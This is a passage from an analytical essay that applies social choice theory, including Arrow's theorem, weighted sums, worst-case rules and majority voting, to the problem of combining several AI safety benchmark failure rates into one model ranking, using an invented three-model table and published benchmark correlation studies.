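An evaluator who knows how many attempts each test allowed can divide each h by that number to get a single-attempt value, then add the values instead of multiplying. The sums are about 13.5 for B, 14.5 for C and 15.7 for A, so B comes first again. But adding brings back the question of how much weight to give a lie relative to a broken rule.

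## Severity weights, sums and worst cases

A severity weight states how much one failure of a given kind counts against one failure of another kind. An evaluator who thinks a broken rule three times as bad as a lie can give rule-breaking a weight of 3 and deception a weight of 1. She then multiplies each failure rate by the weight for its criterion and adds up the results:

w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ.

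Here pᵢ is the model's failure rate on criterion i, and wᵢ is the severity weight. The model with the lowest total comes first. Only the proportions between the weights affect the ranking, because doubling every weight doubles every total.

Blackorby and Bossert consider richer and comparable information the most promising way out of Arrow's theorem. Anyone who averages failure rates already relies on such information and gives each rate a weight of 1.

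### Sums need a common unit

Ranking models by a sum requires a common unit across criteria but not a common zero, because the ranking depends only on the summed differences between models. In the invented table, B's rate of harmful compliance is 1 percentage point higher than A's, its deception rate is 9 points lower and its rule-breaking rate is 6 points higher. With equal weights, B's total is 2 points lower, so B ranks above A. If a faulty judge added 10 points to every model's deception rate, every total would rise by 10 and the order would stay the same.

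The philosopher Shelly Kagan wrote that adding up well-being presupposes numbers that we can compare between people. Nebel (2023) replies in *The Sum of Well-Being* that it presupposes much more. If all criteria shared a merely ordinal scale, an evaluator could say that A's record on deception is worse than B's on rule-breaking, but not whether B's lead on deception outweighs A's leads on the other two criteria.

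In 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers proved a result in the other direction, which Roberts reports. If the criteria have a common unit but their scores are not comparable in any other way, only weighted sums satisfy unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, score independence and non-dictatorship. The reasoning is much the same as for weighted products, but uses the gaps between scores instead of the logarithms of their ratios. The theorem does not determine the order when two totals are equal.

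A common unit requires more than knowing which of two gaps matters more. Suppose the evaluator judges that B's lead over A on deception matters more than A's lead on rule-breaking, which in turn matters more than A's lead on harmful requests. Gaps of 9, 6 and 1 fit this judgement and give B the higher total, but gaps of 6.5, 6 and 1 also fit it and give A the higher total. Roberts proves that if a rule uses only such judgements about the two models it is ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions, it must add up exactly two criteria with equal weight and ignore the rest.

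The evaluator can do better by considering imaginary models. If she decides that six points of rule-breaking matter exactly as much as six points of deception, three points of B's lead on deception remain. She then only has to weigh those three points against one point on harmful requests. A severity weight summarises many such judgements. Roberts remarks that few people realise how much the standard theory relies on options other than the two it is ranking.

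### The worst criterion

An evaluator can judge each model by its highest failure rate instead of adding its rates together. The highest rate is 11 per cent for A (deception), 9 for B (rule-breaking) and 8 for C (harmful requests), so C comes first. The evaluator has to decide which of two rates on different criteria is worse, but the size of the gap doesn't affect the ranking. A would still come last if its deception rate were 90 per cent.

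Common levels are enough for this rule, and they allow few others. If an evaluator may use only the order of the scores across the whole table, no gap can outweigh another, because an increasing function can stretch or shrink any gap. Roberts explains that a single score then decides each model's place. Which score decides may depend on the criterion or on the score's rank among that model's scores. If the evaluator also treats all criteria alike, only the rank can matter. The deciding score could be the worst or the middle one. The middle rates in the invented table are 3 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C, so B would come first if the middle score decided.

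A further condition leads to ranking by the worst score. Applied to people, it requires that someone who is badly off count at least as much as someone better off. Hammond and Strasnick used conditions of this kind in the mid-1970s to derive a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which ranks societies by how their worst-off members fare.

The condition is harder to defend for safety criteria, because nobody owes a criterion anything. A better argument for the worst-case rule is that a hostile user may be able to choose how to make a model fail. Such a user will try the attack the model resists least, so strengthening its other defenses does little good. This supports judging a model by its worst result across several kinds of attack. The argument doesn't extend to deception, because a user whom a chatbot deceives did not choose that failure.

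The worst-case rule also ignores every rate except the worst. A model that failed in 9 per cent of runs on every criterion would tie with B, although it would deceive the user more than four times as often. The usual fix is to compare the second-worst rates when the worst are equal, then the third-worst, and so on. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) recounts a theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers that assumes common levels, equal treatment, strong Pareto, and that criteria on which two models tie do not affect their order. Under these assumptions, the only alternative to the refined worst-case rule is to compare the best rates first, then the second-best, and so on, which few evaluators would want.

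An evaluator who uses the worst-case rule still has to choose severity weights. The rule puts C first only because it treats 11 per cent on deception as worse than 8 per cent on harmful requests. If a harmful answer counts twice as much as other failures, C's worst score becomes 16 and B comes first. If a lie counts half as much as other failures, A's worst score falls to 5.5 and A comes first.

### Treating criteria equally

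Social choice theorists usually require that a rule treat people alike, a condition they call anonymity. Under this condition, if two people exchange levels of welfare and nothing else changes, society is neither better nor worse off. Everyone's weight is then equal, so the weighted sum becomes an unweighted one.

Applied to failure rates, anonymity would make B as safe as a model with B's two rates swapped, which deceived the user in 9 per cent of runs and broke rules in 2 per cent. Someone might judge the two models equally safe after considering the effects of lies and broken rules, but equal treatment of the rates is no reason to do so. What anonymity requires also depends on the design of the test, because swapping the rates for a single attempt is different from swapping the rates for ten attempts.

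Anonymity becomes plausible once the scores measure harm, because a given amount of harm is equally bad whichever kind of failure causes it. But an evaluator needs severity weights to convert failures into harm, and she can't derive those weights from anonymity, which only requires her to treat the resulting amounts equally.

The theorems that single out sums and worst cases also assume that very little about the scores is comparable. Roberts shows that even when both levels and gaps are comparable, a rule can't become more averse to inequality as the inequality grows. For example, if a welfare of 10 for each of two people is just as good as 8 for one and 14 for the other, then it must also be just as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18, because changing the zero and the unit turns each comparison into the others.

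Failure rates have fixed numerical values, so rules that use them need not obey such restrictions. An evaluator could square the rates before adding them, to penalise a model for being very bad at one thing. The totals are then 131 for A, 89 for B and 90 for C, so B barely stays ahead. Cubing the rates instead gives 1,359, 745 and 638, which puts C first. The higher the power, the more each model's largest rate dominates its total, so plain sums and worst cases are the two ends of a continuous range.

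Measuring expected harm favours a plain sum over squares or cubes. If every lie does the same damage, a model that lies in 10 per cent of conversations does five times the damage of one that lies in 2 per cent, but squaring the rates makes it 25 times. To justify squares or cubes, we would need some reason to think that harm grows faster than the rate of lying. It might, for example, if users who often catch a chatbot lying stop believing it even when it warns them of a danger.

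### Six rankings from one table

Arrow's impossibility doesn't rule out the worst-case rule or any weighted sum with at least two positive weights and no negative ones. The evaluator therefore faces Kuhn's problem of too many acceptable rules again. The following table applies six sets of weights to the invented failure rates.

| Weights on harmful requests, deception, rule-breaking | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Ranking |
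|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 15 | 13 | 14 | B, C, A |
| 2, 1, 1 | 16 | 15 | 22 | B, A, C |
| 4, 1, 1 | 18 | 19 | 38 | A, B, C |
| 2, 1, 2 | 19 | 24 | 23 | A, C, B |
| 1, 1, 3 | 21 | 31 | 16 | C, A, B |
| 1, 2, 2 | 29 | 24 | 20 | C, B, A |

Three models can be ranked in six orders without ties, and weights no larger than 4 can produce all six. Small changes in the weights can change the winner. If only one weight changes and the other two stay at 1, B stays first while the weight on harmful requests is between 5/6 and 3. But B loses to C if the weight on rule-breaking exceeds 1.125, and to A if the weight on deception drops below about 0.78. With weights of 54, 44 and 57, all three models total 709, and small changes to those weights can produce any of the six orders.

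According to Okasha, Kuhn concluded from the same difficulty in science that choosing a theory inevitably involves value judgements. That seems true of safety scores too, but it doesn't make every weight reasonable. Someone who counted a white lie as a thousand times worse than instructions for making nerve gas would violate none of Arrow's conditions, but we would still reject that weight because nerve gas does far more harm than a white lie.

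Hedden and Nebel regard a wealth of possible rules as "a virtue, not a vice", because they expect concepts as different as democracy, biodiversity and scientific credibility each to need their own way of combining dimensions. They recommend narrowing the choice with principles that suit the particular concept. This is sensible advice, but less comforting to an evaluator who has only one concept and must publish a ranking. They also allow that for some concepts there may be no fact about which rule is correct.

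### Weights that carry units

Changing the unit of one criterion can change the winner. If the evaluator reports rule-breaking per thousand runs instead of per hundred, the plain sums become 42 for A, 94 for B and 23 for C, so C replaces B in first place. Invariance conditions therefore rule out weighted sums of several criteria when each criterion has its own arbitrary unit.

A natural reply is that the evaluator forgot to convert the weight. A weight of 1 per failure per hundred runs equals a weight of 0.1 per failure per thousand. With the converted weight, the totals are again 15, 13 and 14.

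The philosopher Jacob Nebel develops this reply in several works on well-being. In *Utils and Shmutils* (2021), he argues that a rule should apply to quantities such as 1 util and 2 utils, where a util is a unit of well-being, rather than to the bare numbers 1 and 2. In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), he treats the weights in a sum as dimensional constants, which are numbers with units attached. When the unit of well-being changes, the number in front of it changes too, and the ranking stays the same.

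Prices work the same way. If apples cost £2 a kilogram and milk costs £1 a litre, a shopper can add up the bill without deciding whether a kilogram is more than a litre. If the grocer starts weighing apples in grams, the price becomes £0.002 a gram and the bill is the same. Nebel concludes that a weighted sum of well-being requires no comparisons between people. Morreau and Weymark propose a remedy that works similarly, which is to give the rule the scales as well as the scores. Once someone has decided how to rank lists of scores on one choice of scales, the conversion between scales determines the ranking on every other choice.

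As Sen noticed, invariance conditions cover real changes as well as changes of unit, so they demand the same ranking even when every model really does break rules twice as often. *Ethics without numbers* argues that this demand doesn't follow from any limit on measurement, so it needs a defence of its own. Hedden and Nebel, who call such conditions "highly suspect", mention three possible defences:

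- Nobody could tell the two situations apart, so a ranking that differed between them would be unknowable.
- The two situations are not really distinct.
- Rules that satisfy the condition are simpler and more elegant.

The first two arguments don't hold for failure rates. Testers can tell a model that breaks a rule in 6 of 100 runs from one that does so in 3, and the two models are plainly different. Both arguments are stronger for latent-trait scores whose unit comes from the spread of the tested models. If every model's tendency to deceive doubled, the spread would double too, and the scores would stay the same. Simplicity is a modest advantage, hardly worth giving up the ability to say that a lie counts for less than a broken rule.

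Invariance conditions are therefore no reason to regard weighted sums of failure rates as meaningless. They do show that the weights must come from somewhere other than the test results, however accurate those results are.

Weights with units may not let an evaluator avoid comparing criteria. Hedden and Nebel find many comparisons across dimensions nonsensical, such as asking whether a country's elections are freer than its civil liberties are well protected. As an example of a rule that avoids such comparisons, they choose a reference amount for each dimension, divide each score by its reference amount and add the ratios. An evaluator can adopt such a rule without believing that lies and broken rules have different amounts of some shared property. But if she sets the weights at 1 for deception and 3 for rule-breaking, three points of deception count exactly as much as one point of rule-breaking.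 A buyer can fairly ask her to justify that ratio, whether or not it is called a comparison.

### Where the weights can come from

One possible answer is expected harm, which requires estimates of how much damage each failure does and how often the model will have an opportunity to fail that way. If sᵢ is the severity weight of a failure, nᵢ is the number of opportunities for it in a day, and pᵢ is the probability that it occurs at each opportunity, the expected daily harm is the sum of sᵢ × nᵢ × pᵢ over all criteria.

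How often each kind of failure could occur can matter as much as its severity. Suppose a public website and a hospital both consider a harmful answer 40 times as bad as a lie, and a broken rule as bad as a lie. Each expects ten occasions a day for deception and ten for rule-breaking, but the website receives one harmful request a day, while the hospital's internal system receives one every four days. Multiplying severity by daily occasions gives the weights on the failure rates for harmful answers, deception and rule-breaking, which are 40, 10 and 10 for the website and 10, 10 and 10 for the hospital. A is therefore the best choice for the website and B for the hospital, although the two agree about severity.

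Expected harm has the advantage that evidence can correct it. But someone must still decide how to compare the harm to a deceived patient with the harm to a crime victim, and what to assume about failures too rare for anyone to have counted their effects.

Alternatively, users could set the weights. This suits a hospital that knows its own needs. But people defrauded with a chatbot's help would have no say, because they are not its users. Developers could also abuse this freedom by choosing weights after seeing the results. With the weights in the table above, A's developer could advertise 4, 1, 1, B's could advertise 1, 1, 1, and C's could advertise 1, 1, 3. Each model would then rank first under its own developer's weights. Publishing the weights before the tests would make this harder.

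User choice also doesn't produce a single public ranking. LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, builds such a ranking by fitting a single quality score for each model to all the votes. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues object that users with different priorities, such as safety and creativity, may not share a single measure of quality. In one of their examples, 60 per cent of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40 per cent rank them in reverse. The fitted scores put a, b and c at the top, the three models the minority likes least.

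Haghtalab and colleagues propose a method that limits how many users can prefer any one excluded model to everything in the top k places, ideally to no more than one in k. In the example, 40 per cent prefer f to all of the top three, which exceeds the ideal limit of a third. Such a list would help a large minority worried about one kind of failure find a suitable model near the top. But a model could then rank high because it suits one group, so readers shouldn't treat the list as an order of safety.

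Equal weights are still a choice, because their effect, like that of equal exponents, depends on how the evaluator divides up the criteria. Okasha observes that an ambiguous criterion can always be clarified by splitting it. For example, Copernicus's astronomy had simpler mathematics than Ptolemy's but was no easier to calculate with, so simplicity can be split into mathematical simplicity and ease of calculation. The evaluator must then choose another weight. If an evaluator splits rule-breaking into breaking the user's rules and breaking the developer's rules, and each model fails equally often on both, equal weights give C a total of 15, A 18 and B 22, which moves B from first place to last.

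Drawing the weights at random doesn't restore neutrality. If every combination of weights that adds up to 1 is equally likely, B comes first in 42.6 per cent of draws, C in 31.6 per cent and A in 25.8 per cent. These shares would change if the evaluator reported rule-breaking per thousand runs, because the same method of drawing weights would then make different exchange rates between a broken rule and a lie more likely.

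### A panel that disagrees

An evaluator who distrusts her own judgement might ask a panel of three experts to choose the weights. Suppose each expert chooses a different set from the table.

| Expert (invented) | Weights on harmful requests, deception, rule-breaking | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 1, 1 | A, B, C |
| Second | 1, 1, 1 | B, C, A |
| Third | 1, 1, 3 | C, A, B |

These are the same three orders that the separate criteria gave, so a majority vote again produces a cycle. Each expert has a coherent ranking and a scoring rule that avoids Arrow's theorem, but the theorem applies again because the panel has to merge the rankings.

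Arrow's theorem still applies when all three experts use weighted sums. Weighted sums can produce every strict order of these models, so a panel free to choose its weights can present any combination of strict orders, which is all the variety the proof requires. The voters are now people, so the usual objections to a dictator also apply, and an expert whom the evaluator invited and then ignored would have reason to complain.

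If the evaluator knows only the experts' rankings, she might award points for each place. Roberts describes this as a reasonable guess for someone who would like to add up strengths of preference but can't observe them. Without other information, the gap between two neighbouring places is as likely to be larger than another such gap as smaller, so she may as well treat the gaps as equal. On this panel, every model gets the same total, because each comes first once, second once and third once.

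The experts' weights contain more information than their rankings, and an obvious way to use it is to average the weights. With the numbers as given, the averages are 2, 1 and about 1.67, and A comes first with a total of 18. But only the proportions within each expert's list matter, so the first expert could equally well have written 1, 0.25, 0.25. If all three experts set the weight on harmful requests at 1 instead of the weight on deception, the averages become 1, 0.75 and about 1.42, and C comes first with about 13.2, ahead of A with 13.5. The ranking changes because the weights have no common unit, this time between people.

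The evaluator can avoid the impossibility by using only the ratios between each expert's weights. For each pair of criteria, at least one expert considers the two failures equally bad, and the other experts' ratios are never both above 1 or both below 1. The median ratio is therefore 1 for every pair, which puts B first. The geometric mean also depends only on ratios, but it gives weights of about 1.59, 1 and 1.44, which put A first. Using only ratios therefore removes the impossibility among the experts, but the evaluator again has more than one acceptable rule.

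A plain average would make sense if the experts stated severity in a unit that meant the same to all of them, such as the cost of repairing the damage. Experts who considered every kind of failure more serious would then have more influence on the result, which is appropriate if the panel is estimating a cost. Ratings from 1 to 10 don't provide such a unit by themselves. *The comparability of subjective scales* raises the same doubt about happiness surveys. Two people who both answer 7 out of 10 may not be equally happy, because they may interpret the scale differently. A panel could reduce the doubt by agreeing on an example for each rating, as with instructions to a judge.

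*Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) considers another common unit, the smallest difference a person can notice. This unit would suit a panel badly, because an expert who could distinguish twenty grades of seriousness would have more influence than one who could distinguish five, even if the second knew more about the harm.

Experts may not need an exact common unit. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, looks for a compromise between comparing people's welfare precisely and not comparing it at all. Sen had begun work on this in 1970. In a later example of his, which Roberts quotes, we can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't measure anyone's welfare precisely.

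The same approach can settle part of a dispute about severity. Suppose the three experts talk and agree that a lie and a broken rule are equally bad. They still disagree about how bad a harmful answer is, but all accept that it is at least as bad as a lie and at most two and a half times as bad. B has the lowest total for every weight in that range, so they can rank B first without agreeing on an exact weight.

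## Whether a scoring rule must handle every pattern of results

Experts who can't agree even on a range of severity weights may prefer a rule that needs none, such as majority voting among the criteria. This rule uses only the order of the models on each criterion, so Arrow's theorem applies to it. In the invented table, it produces a cycle. But the theorem assumes that a rule must return a ranking for every pattern of orders. If patterns like the one in that table never occurred, majority voting could meet Arrow's other conditions and always return a ranking.

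### Choosing a rule before the results are in

Arrow defended this assumption by arguing that someone who chooses a procedure without knowing the voters' tastes needs one "defined for every logically possible set of individual orderings", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. Evaluators have a similar reason to want a rule that handles every pattern of results. If they choose the rule after seeing the results, they can pick one that makes a particular model win. If they commit to a rule before testing, they don't know which pattern will turn up, and three criteria can order three models in 2,197 ways, counting ties.

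Arrow allowed that we sometimes know in advance that certain preferences won't occur. If several people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, a procedure for combining their preferences never has to handle someone who wants a smaller one. By his reasoning, a scoring rule has to handle only the patterns of results that the evaluator can't rule out in advance.

Okasha reports another argument, from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, which applies even once the results are known. Kolm argued that justifying a choice by the actual results requires considering what one would have chosen if they had been different. For example, a developer might ask how far its model's deception rate must fall to overtake a rival. A good evaluator should be able to answer, even though the question is about results that don't exist yet.

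### Criteria that could not have turned out otherwise

Some criteria can rank a given set of options in only one way, unlike voters, who can change their minds. Hurley made this point about moral values, and Morreau (2013) made it about scientific theories in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*. How well a theory fits the data depends on what the data turn out to be, whereas its simplicity depends only on the theory. For example, no experiment could change which of two statistical models has fewer adjustable parameters.

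Morreau shows how much this matters with a toy model of science, in which a theory is a set of possible states of the world. His example ranks seven theories by two criteria, simplicity and fit with the data. Two such rankings could in principle combine in about 2.2 billion ways, but at most 511 can occur in his example. This is because simplicity ranks the theories in only one way, and a theory that says more can never fit the data better than a theory it implies. He concludes that Arrow's theorem does not limit the choice of theories in this model.

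Okasha agrees that some criteria are fixed in this way, but thinks the conclusion is premature. Since the late 1970s, social choice theorists have found many collections that leave some patterns out but on which Arrow's other conditions still conflict. To rule out a conflict, one would have to produce a rule that meets those conditions on the patterns that remain.

John Weymark found such a rule for two criteria, one fixed and one free, neither of which ever ties two options. He also proved that any such rule has the drawback that, among any three options, a single criterion always decides at least one pair.

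Suppose everyone knew before testing that the models would rank A, B, C on harmful requests, as in the invented table, but could finish in any order without ties on deception. An evaluator could always put A first and rank B and C by deception. This rule always returns a ranking, and it satisfies weak Pareto and Arrow's independence condition. Neither criterion is a dictator, because the rule ranks C above B when C does better on deception, despite their order on harmful requests, and it ranks A above B even when B does better on deception. But A's developer could let its model deceive every user without losing first place.

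The evaluator might try to avoid this by declaring a tie whenever the two criteria rank a pair differently. If the ranking on deception is B, C, A, then A ties with both B and C, so B and C must tie with each other. But B does better than C on both criteria, so weak Pareto requires B to rank higher. The overall ranking must therefore follow one of the criteria on at least one pair where they differ. Since only one ranking of that pair is possible on harmful requests, the criteria can differ on it in only one way, and the overall ranking follows the same criterion every time they do.

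Whether any safety criteria are fixed depends partly on what counts as the same model. If a model is a particular set of trained weights, every criterion is fixed, because the model's chance of failing a given test under given settings could not have been different. But if a model is a product that its developer retrains under the same name, hardly any criterion is fixed. Okasha raises a similar question about theories, which some philosophers identify by their historical descent rather than their content.

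Knowledge available before testing matters more to an evaluator who has to choose a rule in advance. She can count a statistical model's parameters before collecting any data, but she can't know failure rates until someone runs the tests. She can still predict a few comparisons. Suppose a list includes a chatbot and the same chatbot behind a filter that can only replace answers with refusals. Apart from chance, the filtered version can't comply with more harmful requests or refuse fewer harmless ones. This resembles Morreau's pairs of theories in which one implies the other. But it fixes the order of only one pair, and most models on a public list come from different developers.

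### New models under an old rule

Unrestricted domain requires a scoring rule to handle every way the same set of models might have performed. The usual argument for such a rule is that future models may behave in unexpected ways. Strictly speaking, this argument doesn't support unrestricted domain, because next year's models are different options rather than the same models with different results.

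One could treat A, B and C as labels that pass from old models to new ones. Morreau advises against this, because Arrow's independence condition would then become the stronger condition of neutrality. Independence concerns the same pair of models in different tables. Neutrality also covers different pairs, so if the criteria order X and Y just as they order A and B, the overall order of X and Y must match that of A and B.

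Morreau prefers to state neutrality explicitly. He calls a collection of tables rich if every way the criteria could order three options appears for some three options in some table. He proves that with finitely many criteria and a rich collection, no rule satisfies neutrality, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship together. A collection can be rich even if some criteria are fixed. In his example, twelve theories are divided into four groups of three. Their simplicity is the same in every table but follows a different pattern in each group, while their fit to the data can vary freely. The collection is therefore rich, even though no three theories could be ordered in every way.

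The argument from future models therefore leads to an impossibility if neutrality is reasonable, as it seems to be for an evaluator who has only ranks. It would be odd to let deception outweigh the other criteria when comparing two of OpenAI's models but not when comparing two of Google's. Morreau notes that simplicity may matter more in one science than in another, and deception may likewise matter more for a medical chatbot than for a coding assistant. This is a reason to apply neutrality only within lists of similar models, but most lists contain similar models.

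### Patterns that prevent cycles

Majority voting is neutral and satisfies Arrow's independence condition, so an evaluator who uses it has to worry only about cycles. Suppose no criterion ties any two models, and majorities put A above B, B above C and C above A. More than half of the criteria put A above B, and more than half put B above C, so at least one criterion must do both and rank the models A, B, C. By the same reasoning, at least one must rank them B, C, A and at least one C, A, B. These are the three orders in the invented table. A cycle in the other direction requires the reverse of each order.

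In a cycle, then, each of the three models comes first on some criterion, second on another and last on another. Any regularity in the results that prevents this also prevents cycles. Gordienko and colleagues study three such regularities:

- *Single-peaked results.* The models can stand in a line, for instance from the most permissive to the most cautious, so that each criterion has a favourite and likes models less the further they are from it on either side. Of any three models, the one in the middle of the line never comes last.
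- *Group-separable results.* Any set of three or more models splits into two groups such that every criterion puts one whole group above the other, though criteria may disagree about which group is better. Of any three models, one never comes second.
- *Near-unanimous results.* Any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of models. In a cycle, some criteria disagree about two pairs.

The invented table has none of these regularities. But if A deceived users in 4 per cent of runs instead of 11, the order on deception would be B, A, C. A would then never come last, and the results would be single-peaked along the line B, A, C. Majority voting would rank A, the model in the middle of that line, first, followed by B and then C.

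An even number of criteria can still cause trouble, because majorities can tie. Suppose two criteria give the orders C, A, B and B, C, A. These are single-peaked, but A ties with B and B ties with C, even though C beats A on both criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hervé Moulin's remedy, which is to add an imaginary voter with a fixed ranking that fits the same line. An evaluator could likewise add an imaginary criterion, but would have to choose its ranking, and that ranking would break every tie.

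### Evidence from accuracy and speed

Gordienko and colleagues examined how often real results have these regularities, using published results for 23 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They dropped one model for which most subjects were missing and formed 83 sets of between three and nine models. The benchmark has six measures, four of accuracy and two of efficiency, and they used all 42 combinations of three or more of these as sets of criteria. Pairing each set of models with each set of criteria gave 3,486 pairings, and one table per subject for each pairing gave 198,702 results tables. They compared these with tables of the same sizes in which every criterion ranks the models at random.

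| Share of tables (per cent) | Exam results | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting is transitive | 93.65 | 66.64 |
| Single-peaked | 69.12 | 34.70 |
| Group-separable | 76.92 | 36.64 |
| Near-unanimous | 28.08 | 5.38 |

The exam results are clearly more orderly than chance, but much of that order comes from the four nearly identical accuracy measures. Majority voting was transitive in 99.94 per cent of tables with two of these measures and one efficiency measure, where the two accuracy measures can usually outvote the third criterion. With only one accuracy measure, it was transitive in about 81 per cent.

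Majority voting is less likely to be transitive when there are more models to rank. With random rankings of three models on three criteria, it is transitive 94.4 per cent of the time, so the intransitive pattern in the invented table is fairly rare. With nine models and three criteria, the figure falls to 14.2 per cent. For the study's one set of nine models, it was 80.0 per cent with three criteria and 58.5 per cent with four.

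None of these criteria measures safety, but the team also used some that come a little closer. They compared results for six conventional classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) on 63 datasets, using accuracy and two kinds of robustness to corrupted data as criteria. Majority voting was transitive on 51 of these datasets, although only 17 had any of the three regularities. On 80 other datasets, with accuracy and two measures of computing time as criteria, it was transitive on 40. The regularities guarantee a ranking, but majority voting often produces one without them.

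Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the results for these regularities and using majority voting if they are present. If they are absent, an evaluator can check whether majority voting still gives a ranking, or at least whether one model beats all the others. This is sensible advice for studying existing results. An evaluator who has to announce a rule in advance must also say how she will rank the models if there is a cycle. The complete procedure then covers every table, so Arrow's theorem applies to it again.

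Suppose she announces that she will use majority voting when it gives a ranking and average the failure rates when it doesn't. The invented table has a cycle, so she averages, and B ranks above A. If C's rate of rule-breaking then rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the cycle disappears and majority voting ranks the models A, B, C, so A has overtaken B because C got worse. Neither majority voting nor averaging alone lets a third model affect the order of two others, but the combination does.

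A regularity that has held in every table so far could still fail in the next one. In 1,620 of the 3,486 combinations, at least one of the regularities held in all 57 subjects. Gordienko and colleagues calculate that a regularity with this record could still have a true probability of holding as low as 93.7 per cent.

### How safety tests correlate

Researchers studying safety benchmarks have mostly measured how strongly their rankings correlate, on a scale from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared 134 models on eight benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. Truthfulness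 was almost unrelated to strictness about refusing, with a correlation of 0.01.

Other studies find less consistent rankings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on safety tests that supposedly measure the same concept often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively. For benchmarks of agents, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a median correlation of only 0.22. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* found that tests rank models similarly for concrete harms such as fraud, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate, which depend more on context.

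Some of the agreement may come from the tests' design rather than the models' behaviour. In a subset of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that two tests ranked models more similarly if both used a language model to judge free answers. Sharing this method predicted similarity better than testing the same concept did. An evaluator who switched to a different kind of judge might therefore lose the regularity that made majority voting work.

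The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is the best candidate for a stable pattern. Desai and colleagues also found it, and their results held for models released both before and after October 2024. But a trade-off can prevent cycles in an unwelcome way, by making another criterion a dictator. Suppose the order on harmless requests were exactly the reverse of the order on harmful ones, and truthfulness were the third criterion. The first two would cancel out on every pair of models, so the majority ranking would always be the ranking by truthfulness.

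Close agreement between criteria has a similar effect. If HarmBench and SORRY-Bench always gave the same order, they would outvote any third criterion, and each would count as a dictator. Real correlations are weaker, so the other criteria have some influence, but cycles are also possible. Even a strong correlation makes a pattern of results rare rather than impossible. Developers are also trying to build models that refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, and success would weaken the trade-off that an evaluator might want to rely on.

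### Only one table

The economist Paul Samuelson objected in 1967 that Arrow's framework was irrelevant to his approach, because a society has only one set of preferences and needs only one ranking. An evaluator might say that she has a single results table and doesn't care what her rule would do with others. Arrow's independence condition compares different tables, so it doesn't apply to a single one.

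In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, answered Samuelson with impossibility theorems for a single table. Their theorems replace independence with neutrality, applied to different pairs within the same table, and require the table to contain enough variety. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Feldman and Serrano, 2008) gives a simple version for two criteria, which the first two columns of the invented table can illustrate.

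The order on harmful requests is A, B, C and the order on deception is B, C, A. B does better than C on both, so weak Pareto puts B above C. A does better than both B and C on harmful requests, and worse than both on deception. By neutrality, A must therefore rank above both, below both or level with both. It can't be level with both, because B ranks above C. If A is above both, the overall ranking is the one for harmful requests, and if A is below both, it is the one for deception, so one criterion is a dictator in either case.

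With all three columns, the evaluator can escape by declaring a three-way tie, since no model does better than another on every criterion. A fourth model can close this escape. Suppose an invented model D fails in 9 per cent of runs on harmful requests, 8 per cent on deception and 12 per cent on rule-breaking. With more than two criteria, Feldman and Serrano strengthen neutrality so that a model which wins one comparison also wins any other in which it has at least as much support and no more opposition. The argument then has three steps:

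1. B does better than D on every criterion, so B ranks above D. A does better than both on harmful requests and rule-breaking, and worse than both on deception. As before, A must rank above both or below both.
2. If A ranks below both, deception alone has defeated the other two criteria. By the stronger neutrality condition, it then wins every comparison and is a dictator.
3. If A ranks above both, consider C. If A also ranks above C, harmful requests has defeated the other two criteria alone. If not, C is at least level with A and so above B, which means that rule-breaking has defeated the other two alone.

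The earlier theorems required far more variety. According to Feldman and Serrano, Parks's version needs at least 3ⁿ options for n criteria, which means 27 models for three criteria and 19,683 for nine, more than any safety ranking includes. A short list of models can meet Feldman and Serrano's conditions.

A dictator in a single table may be harmless, however. The term means only that the overall ranking agrees with one criterion wherever that criterion prefers one model to another. In the original invented table, averaging all three columns ranks the models B, C, A. Deception ranks them in the same order, so it counts as a dictator even though the evaluator weighted every criterion equally. Hylland made the same point about voting, where one person may happen to be on the winning side every time. Feldman and Serrano reply that other societies have other preferences, and that a dictator would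 be unacceptable in many of them. That seems right, but it means considering more than one table, which Samuelson had refused to do.

Samuelson attacked neutrality instead, calling it "monstrously 'unreasonable'". He imagined two people, one of whom has a box of 100 chocolates. We may think it better to give one chocolate to the other person. Each further transfer also benefits the second person and harms the first, so neutrality requires us to approve of it too, until the second person has all 100. Feldman and Serrano answer that society could treat every division as equally good, and that any procedure that counts preferences without weighing their strength is neutral. The second reply explains why majority voting is neutral, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the strength of preferences should count.

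Failure rates show the size of each lead, at least in number of failures. Adding the first two columns of the invented table gives 4 for B, 12 for A and 13 for C. B ranks above A because its nine-point lead on deception outweighs A's one-point lead on harmful requests. A ranks above C because its seven-point lead on harmful requests outweighs C's six-point lead on deception. This ranking violates neutrality, which requires the same criterion to decide both comparisons. An evaluator who trusts the sizes of these leads can reject neutrality for that reason, but one who has only the ranks can't.

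## Unanimity and priority among safety criteria

Weak Pareto requires a scoring rule to rank one system above another whenever every criterion does. Okasha thinks no rational scientist could use a rule that violated it. Non-dictatorship forbids a rule from always following one criterion regardless of the others. Okasha accepts that condition too, as long as every criterion is relevant, but he discusses an argument against it that is somewhat persuasive for safety scores.

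### Apparent exceptions to weak Pareto

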